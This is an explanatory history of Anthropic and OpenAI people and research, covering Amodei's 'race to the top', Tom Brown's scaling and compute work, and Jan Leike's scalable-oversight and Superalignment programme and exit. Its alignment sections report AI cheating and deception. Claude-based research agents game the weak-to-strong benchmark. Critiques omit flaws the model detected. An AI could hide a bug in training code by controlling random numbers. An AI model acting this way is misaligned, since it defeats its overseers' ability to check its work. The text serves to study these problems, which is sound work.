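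Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier changes how the others behave. He calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he presents the alternative to building AI as forgoing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

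The best evidence for this reply is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. Dubach objects that shared regulatory pressure could explain the similarity equally well. Governments did apply such pressure, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But the officials who asked for those promises could cite Anthropic's policy, and by then OpenAI's, as examples. Anthropic therefore probably led companies to adopt the practice sooner and shaped it, even if some such rules would have come anyway. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied the original policy will treat Anthropic's retreat from the pause commitment as permission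 to weaken their own.

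## Tom Brown goes from preference experiments to GPT-3 and Anthropic's computing

Tom Brown, the other 2017 author among Anthropic's founders, is the company's Chief Compute Officer, responsible for the computers that train and run Claude. When he left OpenAI, he knew how to build very large training systems and had come to believe that models would keep improving as they got larger. He brought less of a research programme on human preferences, although he had co-written two papers about them.

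### Start-ups, OpenAI, Google and OpenAI again

Brown began as a start-up engineer. The Org, a site that publishes company staff charts, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of three friends. In 2014 some friends told him that AI might reach human level within their lifetimes. The idea seemed "kinda crazy" to him but too important to ignore, according to remarks quoted by IANS in *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026). He began to study AI on his own.

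According to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-made summary of an interview with the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Brown spent six months on machine-learning courses, practice competitions and basic mathematics. He then got into OpenAI by offering to do engineering, such as building a version of the video game StarCraft for AI agents to play. He says he was one of the first 20 employees. OpenAI started in December 2015, and Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found a campaign-donation record from 2016 in which Brown described himself as not employed, so he probably joined during 2016.

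Brown's work on the 2017 paper seems to have included a good deal of software. That August, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the human-feedback system, through his account on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Profiles of Brown either give no dates for his time at Google Brain or disagree about them. His papers narrow the dates down, but the exact months he arrived and left remain uncertain. He was at Google by the time the 2017 paper appeared at a conference late that year, and he worked there with Ian Goodfellow's group on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. In one paper, he and four colleagues made a printable sticker that caused image classifiers to report a toaster. He was still at Google in September 2018, when he, Christiano, Goodfellow and three others published *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. A year later he was back at OpenAI,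 as a co-author of the paper that applied human preferences to GPT-2.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI, including Brown and Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Researchers already knew that bigger models did better. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much better, by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

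They measured performance by the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. If computing power is the only limit, and the developers divide it well between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a simple formula:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training and $C_c$ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to about 2.67. The model would then give the correct next fragment a typical probability of 6.9% instead of 5.0%.

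That is a small improvement for ten times the computation, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much ($2^{20}$). The formula mattered because it held over seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, called himself "only kind of tangentially related" to this work and "an end consumer" of its graphs. He attributed the approach to a group of physicists, who looked for laws that predicted well even if nobody could explain them. Kaplan and colleagues credited Brown and three others with the efficient model code that the experiments ran on.

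Part of the 2020 paper's recipe, spending most of any extra computation on making the model larger, turned out to be wrong. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, and that GPT-3 and its rivals were too large for the amount of text they had learned from.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, with Brown as the first of 31 authors. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. In his talk that August, Brown presented it as a test of three predictions:

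1. The loss would keep falling along the same curve.
2. Larger models would get better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training.
3. A lower loss would mean better performance on practical tasks.

Brown said he had given the first prediction about a 60% chance, and that the physicists were more confident. It held after a roughly thousandfold increase in computation over GPT-2, which the formula implies would cut loss by about 29%. The team checked the other two predictions on dozens of tasks, and both mostly held. One exception was natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where GPT-3 did no better than random guessing. Brown said he didn't know why.

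The engineering was difficult because the model was far too big for any one chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing the model therefore took at least 11 chips, and training it took several times more memory. The team split single calculations across several chips and put different layers of the network on different chips, so the chips had to exchange results constantly.

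The amount of arithmetic was just as large. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion fragments:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

A single chip doing 30 trillion operations a second would need more than 330 years.

Summify credits Brown with the switch from TPUs, Google's AI chips, to GPUs, the more general processors that Nvidia sells. Microsoft supplied the GPU cluster under the partnership that had damaged Amodei's trust in OpenAI's leaders. Brown called GPT-3 "incredibly expensive and inconvenient", said it needed "a crazy distributed system" to run, and thought its design was out of date compared with Google's T5 model. Two of T5's developers had emailed him advice, so some expertise passed between the laboratories without anyone changing jobs.

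### What Brown took to Anthropic

Brown traces Anthropic's founding to the scaling results. In the September 2026 remarks quoted by IANS, he said the results gave the founders "kind of the confidence" that AI would keep advancing quickly, and shortened his own estimate of the time until human-level AI from about 50 years to less than ten. The founders' publications fit this account. Four of the seven co-wrote the scaling laws paper and five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, while only two worked on OpenAI's research on human preferences in language.

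His conviction was probably newer than the 2026 account suggests. Giving a prediction a 60% chance leaves a lot of doubt, and it was GPT-3 that proved the prediction right. Many others were surprised too. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on gwern.net, says that most people, including its author, had expected the gains from size to run out.

In the August 2020 talk, Brown also described the problem that preference training addresses. He said GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next fragment of text and would not readily do anything else. Less than a year before, he had co-written a paper on using human feedback to change this, but he didn't mention that method in the talk. He asked for more research on making models interpretable and robust, which he called "the most obvious public good". Amodei used the same idea a few months later in his memo on public-good companies.

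In the GPT-3 paper, however, Brown and his co-authors named learning a model's objective from humans as a promising direction. He is also an author of Anthropic's two 2022 papers on preference training, but each has dozens of authors, so it is hard to tell what he did. Most likely, he supported preference learning and helped build the systems it ran on, while others decided the direction of the research.

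GPT-3, its code and the Microsoft cluster all stayed at OpenAI, so Brown and his colleagues had to build a new training system at Anthropic with much less money. Their experience mattered more there than it would have at a large company. Google and DeepMind each trained a model larger than GPT-3 within two years, without Brown. Doing the same would have been much harder for a small new company without people who had already trained a large model.

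Anthropic's infrastructure lagged behind its research. According to Summify, the company held back the first Claude in 2022 partly because its systems for serving users were not ready.

### Anthropic's computing agreements

Anthropic spent \$5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half its \$11.6 billion revenue, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute*.

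Anthropic's first very large agreement was with Google. In 2025 Anthropic announced access to around a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, figures also listed in *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy \$30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft agreed to invest up to \$5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to \$10 billion, according to the investors' guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

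Anthropic's 2026 agreements were larger. In April Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of additional TPU capacity from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, starting in 2027. The investment site inter.capital puts this at about 3.5 gigawatts. It also describes an April agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, worth more than \$100 billion. In May Anthropic began renting Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

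Anthropic's stock-market filings show how much it has promised each supplier. Sean (2026) reports the minimum payments to the three cloud companies in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Forlini reports the other two figures.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least \$121.3 billion | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least \$110.0 billion | The same |
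| Microsoft | At least \$44.9 billion | The same |
| SpaceX | Up to \$120.5 billion through 2029 | Either side can end it on 90 days' notice |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | \$125.2 billion in rent | Five-year lease |

Anthropic Direct is a plan to depend less on the cloud companies, which sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it and compete with it. Partners will find the land and electricity and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the equipment. The compute team has hired a veteran of Google's chip work, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). A month earlier, it hired the founder of the British bank Monzo (Constantin, *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*, 2026).

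Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, so it can buy from more suppliers, but specialists have to tune the software separately for each kind. In the interview summarised by Summify, Brown said this was worth the trouble because the company gains capacity and can match chips to tasks. By October 2026 Anthropic was using chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, with software that assigns work among them. Brown had dealt with a smaller version of this problem when OpenAI moved GPT-3 from TPUs to GPUs. But Anthropic could sign contracts of this size only because it had customers and investors, so the contracts are weak evidence of Brown's personal contribution.

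EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the November 10 filing lists \$900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of this, \$70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Revenue at the second-quarter rate would be only about \$46 billion a year, so Anthropic is relying on rapid growth or new capital. The minimum payments also make it more expensive for Anthropic to hold back. If it pauses training, it still owes the money, although it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

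SpaceX could give notice on its first agreement with Anthropic from January 2027, before much of the replacement capacity is ready. At full delivery, the SpaceX agreements cost about \$3.1 billion a month, or \$37 billion a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Anthropic expects about \$45.8 billion of computing from its longer-term suppliers in the year to September 2027.

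### Brown in Washington

Brown said in the 2025 interview that the main obstacles to building data centres were electricity and permits, especially in the United States. Governments strongly influence both, and in 2026 he began appearing publicly with senior officials. In September he talked with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers. CEOInterviews.AI, a site that collects executives' talks, reports that Brown urged countries to build more data centres.

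Anthropic's relations with the US government had been poor since February, when the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. According to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted by Shultz, Brown bought a house in Washington in 2026 and wanted to build relationships there. Shultz, who is critical of Anthropic, calls Brown the company's back channel to the White House and says he has reportedly eased its relations with Musk as well.

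On September 29, Brown joined a White House panel on energy, chips and AI safety with Musk and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic depends on both men's companies for computing power.

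## Jan Leike goes from DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, just after Amodei's group had left. He had spent four years at DeepMind, according to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He brought a plan for training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge without help. The Superalignment team, the project he is best known for, began in July 2023.

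### Recursive reward modelling

Leike had worked out the plan at DeepMind with five colleagues, including Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. The three of them were half of the 2017 authors, and Martic was still at DeepMind in 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) keeps the reward model separate from the agent, as the 2017 method did. It assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

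Sometimes even judging is too hard. A person can't reliably assess a long stretch of machine code, or the effect of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such tasks the team proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help a person judge harder ones:

1. A person trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task they can judge unaided.
2. The person starts training a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task. $A_1$ helps them judge its work, for example by summarising it or checking parts of it. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements.
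3. $A_2$ then helps the person judge the work of $A_3$, and so on. At each stage, $A_{k-1}$ helps to train $A_k$.

Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to make many judgements and read a whole book for each one. Assistant agents could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and produces much less text, so the person can first train the assistants with ordinary feedback, then use their reports to judge the novels.

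The team's other example was an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another agent that reviews whether the experiments are sound and the results are new. Five years later, Leike's team at OpenAI made it their goal to build an AI system that does research.

Leike and colleagues compared the method to a hierarchy in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a behaviour $x$ that passes the person's test $\varphi$:

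$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once is a problem of this kind. No known method is fast on every map, but anyone can check a proposed route. Adding an assistant corresponds to a harder kind of problem:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Here $x$ has to pass the test whatever $y$ is. For instance, $x$ could be a plan and $y$ an objection to it. A person can't consider every possible objection, but an assistant can look for the most damaging one and let the person judge it. Each further assistant adds another layer. Mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with a finite number of layers, so the method might cover a very wide range of tasks. This assumes that training finds the best plans and objections.

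### The obstacles

The team listed five problems that could stop reward modelling from working on harder tasks, with possible remedies.

| Obstacle | What could go wrong | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to give enough judgements | Learn from existing films and text |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges unfamiliar situations | Keep giving feedback while the agent learns |
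| Reward hacking | The agent exploits a flaw in the reward model, or tampers with it | Train agents to search for such flaws, then correct them |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake does serious harm, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient | Block some actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right but the agent still behaves badly, because its training fell short | Adjust the rewards to the agent's weaknesses |

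Some remedies looked affordable. The team estimated that people could annotate every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, for \$50 million. The estimate assumes ten hours of work per hour of film, at \$10 an hour.

Recursion adds other problems. If the person forgets to have an assistant check some aspect of the work, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. Mistakes may also build up from one agent to the next. For example, if each agent preserved 95% of what the person wanted and nothing corrected the losses, only about 60% would be left after ten rounds ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The team suggested training agents to look for and counteract such mistakes, but left open whether this would work. They warned readers not to treat the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

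### Book summaries

OpenAI had just lost Amodei and Brown, and Christiano left during 2021. But Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the 2020 summarisation project, were still there and worked with Leike on its follow-up.

In 2021 this group trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Someone who hasn't read a book needs a long time to judge a summary of it, but can do so much faster with the model's chapter summaries. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes this as an example of recursive reward modelling. Errors can build up with this method. If a chapter summary leaves out an important event, a person who relies on that summary won't notice that the event is also missing from the book summary.

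Leike and Christiano both co-wrote this work, and it drew on ideas from each of them. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei had proposed a related method at OpenAI called iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard problem into easier ones for copies of a model to solve, and a new model learns from the combined result. The DeepMind agenda described recursive reward modelling as a version of this idea and acknowledged detailed feedback from Christiano. OpenAI would therefore probably have tried something similar without Leike.

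In a related project, OpenAI trained a model to search the web and support its answers with quotations and links, so that people could check the facts. On simple questions, people already preferred its answers to ones written by humans.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT (2022) applied the 2017 method to OpenAI's commercial language models. GPT-3 often failed to do what a user asked. Lowe and Leike led the team that trained it to follow instructions, in three stages:

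1. People wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model trained against the reward model. The team mixed in some ordinary text prediction so that it would keep its other skills.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, about 135 times as many. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. In late 2022, Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that he would have been "super amazed" by a result equivalent to making the model five times larger. He wrote that the training used about 50,000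 human comparisons and 300,000 practice answers, few enough for people to have judged every answer by hand.

InstructGPT largely used the method that OpenAI had applied to summaries in 2020, before Leike arrived. He called the summary work the first convincing demonstration that RLHF works on language models. His move therefore probably wasn't necessary for InstructGPT, although he helped run it after OpenAI had lost several people who knew the method.

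InstructGPT showed that people's preferences could make a model much more useful, but the tasks were mostly easy for people to judge. The models still failed to follow some simple instructions, stated falsehoods and complied with some harmful requests. Some customers found them less creative than the original, and when asked for a joke, InstructGPT tended to tell one of the same five or so.

It also learned to follow instructions in other languages, although nearly all its training examples were in English. When Leike asked in German for a summary, it sometimes wrote one in English. He told Filan that nobody knew why some lessons carried over to new situations and others, such as refusing to help with crimes, often didn't.

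After the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, this work moved out of the alignment team. By mid-2023, probably more than a hundred people across OpenAI were working on it. Leike's group focused on systems that people would not be able to judge.

### Model-written critiques

In 2022 OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, each of which answered a question about a text. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average than people working without them. The comments also helped people find flaws in summaries that human writers had deliberately made plausible but wrong.

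Leike found this result surprisingly strong, because the task wasn't hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were. He suggested that the people might not have been very careful. If so, the result is weaker evidence about tasks on which even careful people fail.

A model might also notice a flaw and not mention it. The researchers tested for this by comparing two abilities. They trained a model to tell good answers from flawed ones, which measures what it can detect. They then asked a model for written criticism and measured how often it mentioned the flaw. They called the difference the discriminator-critique gap:

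$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy at detecting flaws} - \text{accuracy of written critiques}$$

If a model detects 80% of flaws and its critiques mention 65%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A small gap is reassuring because if one copy of a model planted a bug in some code, another copy would probably recognise and report it. The measured gap was small, but it did not shrink as models got larger, which worried Leike.

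Filan noted that because people choose which critiques to reward, they may train a model to write critiques that merely sound good. If they then used that model to help train the next system, that system would learn to avoid only the faults people notice. Leike agreed that whether this would happen was one of the main questions about scalable oversight. He proposed training a model to deceive and measuring how hard it was to get it past judges who had AI assistance. Assistance also has to suit the person using it. In early experiments, people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask an assistant about faulty code.

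### From the 2018 agenda to OpenAI's approach

Leike, John Schulman and Wu set out OpenAI's approach to alignment in August 2022. *Jan Leike*, a profile by the training programme MATS, credits Leike with developing the approach. Much of it came from the DeepMind agenda, but it had a different aim.

| Point | DeepMind agenda, 2018 | OpenAI approach, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Agents that act as their user intends, even with superhuman abilities | A system aligned enough to do alignment research faster and better than people |
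| Systems | Reinforcement-learning agents, tested mainly on games | Language models that customers already used |
| Human feedback | The basis of the method | The main technique in use, but not enough for AGI |
| Help with judging | Recursive reward modelling, not yet tested | Recursive reward modelling as the main direction, with working examples |
| AI as a researcher | One example of a hard task | One of three main parts of the approach |
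| Easier to judge than to produce? | Assumed for many tasks | Believed to hold for alignment research too |
| Errors in the assistant | May build up from agent to agent | May amplify subtle biases and weaknesses |
| Whose values | Set aside | Set aside |

Much of the change came from language models. In 2018 Leike had expected to teach agents human values almost from nothing, but language models had already learned a great deal about those values from text. Many research tasks also consist of reading and writing text. Leike therefore now thought that people needed only a "minimal viable product", an AI system good enough to help them find the rest of the solution to alignment.

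The DeepMind team had used the same phrase in 2018 for alignment that would be good enough in practice. They had also made the minor suggestion that agents trained to imitate people could serve as research assistants, which OpenAI then made central. OpenAI also admitted to underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, although the 2018 agenda had called interpretability one of the main ways to establish trust in an agent.

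This is the clearest case of Leike taking a research plan from DeepMind to OpenAI. But the plan was already public, and Legg, one of its authors, stayed at DeepMind, which kept working on reward modelling.

### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a very large scale.

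The plan had three parts:

1. Train the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI systems to help them and studying how its training carries over to work that nobody has judged.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the checks catch them.

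Leike wanted to automate almost all of the work, because the remaining human part limits the gain. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work and people's time is the only limit, output grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

The team had about 20 people, and Leike didn't expect it to exceed a hundred. He hoped to run the equivalent of millions of researchers on computers. Automating 90% of the work gives ten times the output, and 99.9% gives a thousand times.

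He gave Filan a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and by mid-2026 the researcher should be mostly built. That left a year to use it to align superintelligence. If the team failed, Leike said, it would have to tell the public.

In the announcement, OpenAI worded its promise of computing power in two slightly different ways. It first promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", and later "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence.

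Leike explained that "secured to date" covered all the computing OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. The promise was therefore for a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it had promised the team 20, however much it bought later. If its total grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2%. Leike hoped to get more if the team needed it, but OpenAI hadn't promised that.

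The wording also didn't specify how much computing power would arrive each year or how much would go to the new team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected others to contribute. Leike said the amount was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly more than all the others combined. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024.

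### Weak-to-strong generalization

In late 2022 Leike wrote that developers should try hard not to rely on generalization, the way a model's training carries over to situations outside it, because they would be "flying blind" unless they judged what a system does in those situations. By mid-2023 the team had a group studying generalization. Leike named Collin Burns as its driving force and said Sutskever had often raised the question too. This part of the programme therefore owed more to his colleagues at OpenAI than to his plan from DeepMind.

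The group's main experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model. Nobody can yet test this with people and superhuman AI, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which Leike and Sutskever co-wrote, used a small language model in place of the person. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The tests covered chess puzzles, 22 sets of language tasks, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

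For each task they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to show how well it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

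Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The PGR is $10/20 = 0.5$. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

The large models usually did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks and only had to learn from the labels what people wanted.

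The researchers then changed the training to favor confident predictions from the large model, even where these contradicted the labels. This raised the typical recovery to nearly 80%. The large model then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than GPT-2. In chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, also helped.

The results were worst in the test with ChatGPT's reward model, which was the closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues found ways to improve the results, but most of the gap remained. The team concluded that simple RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman systems.

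They also gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so it may learn to imitate people's mistakes. GPT-4 had little training in imitating the mistakes of small models. GPT-4's training text also included examples of people doing these tasks well. A superhuman model's training data will include no examples of superhuman work, so its developers may find it harder to draw out its knowledge.

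Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's errors that depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and on what the training rewards. A strong model that trains for too long on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### The objection that AI can't align AI

Many critics thought Leike's plan was circular. An AI system that can do original alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and skilled at thinking about how AI systems misbehave. Filan asked whether such a system would already be dangerous. If so, people would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they could trust it to help. In 2022, OpenAI had listed this possibility among the limitations of its approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed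 the computing power but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

Leike replied that the automated researcher could be much more limited than a superintelligence. It could work on short, well-defined tasks without long-term goals, persistent memory or internet access. It also didn't have to compete with other companies' products, so its developers could accept a slower or less capable system if it was safer. Most importantly, people would only need to judge its research, which he thought was much easier than doing it.

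His evidence came partly from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when two committees assessed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. But they would agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random ($0.25^2 + 0.75^2$), and agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

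Leike conceded that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge. An AI system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling supposedly random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Finding such a flaw might take longer than rewriting the code. He would discard anything that people couldn't check rigorously, which makes the plan safer but might reduce what it produces.

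Other critics thought the help would come too late. Most alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing code and running experiments. An AI system that can do this work can also make AI more capable, so the danger may grow as fast as the help. Leike had acknowledged this problem in March 2022.

Leike answered that companies would automate AI research anyway. Alignment had far fewer researchers than capabilities, so he thought it would gain more from the same automation. Companies could also move computers from one kind of research to the other more easily than people. But while this makes an alignment technique possible, it doesn't give companies a reason to move the computers. One reader of his post worried that if alignment always lags behind, people will eventually lose control of a powerful enough system.

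In 2023 Leike gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of succeeding, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market stood at 15%, but that was for the harder goal of succeeding within four years.

In April 2026, close to the date Leike had set for the automated researcher, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a direct test at Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Claude. The team included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the 2023 experiment. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat comparisons. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about \$18,000.

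AI can therefore already do useful alignment research when a computer can score the results. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-size Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. The researchers caught these tricks, but they knew what a real solution should look like. Leike still thinks the hardest test lies ahead. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models "aren’t really superhuman yet".

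## Jan Leike leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, 2024

Leike left OpenAI ten months after the company announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him, announced his own departure on May 14, 2024. Leike posted early the next day that he had resigned too, and on May 17 he explained why. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company.

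### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his main charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

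The New Yorker investigation of 2026 described a particular incident, which Leike's posts had not done. In February 2024, many employees learned from a newspaper that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip company. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Leike sent Altman a message urging him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved the plan. Amodei had also complained about Altman's honesty before leaving OpenAI.

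Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. This is weak evidence of what he thought, because he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing staff from criticising the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on May 18. They thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and close ties between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. OpenAI had set up Superalignment to work on those future models, so the reply partly defended a different research plan.

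OpenAI described the end of the team as a reorganisation that moved its researchers into the wider research division. One argument for this is that researchers who sit with the people building a model can influence it sooner. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Scattered researchers also have no leader of their own to argue for their share of computing power, and getting enough of it had been the team's main problem.

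### The promise of computing power

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its July 2023 computing power over four years, but six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to this. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who decided on the requests. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

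Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. An even schedule would have given the team 5% of the July 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's total had tripled in the meantime, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, and the team would have been on schedule. OpenAI also never told the team what the schedule was. One of Kahn's sources said it could have been 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

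Murati's reported answer to Leike is therefore better evidence than the percentages. When he complained, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this account is right, a senior executive who helped decide on the team's requests didn't expect OpenAI to keep its promise. OpenAI then dissolved the team with more than three years of the schedule left.

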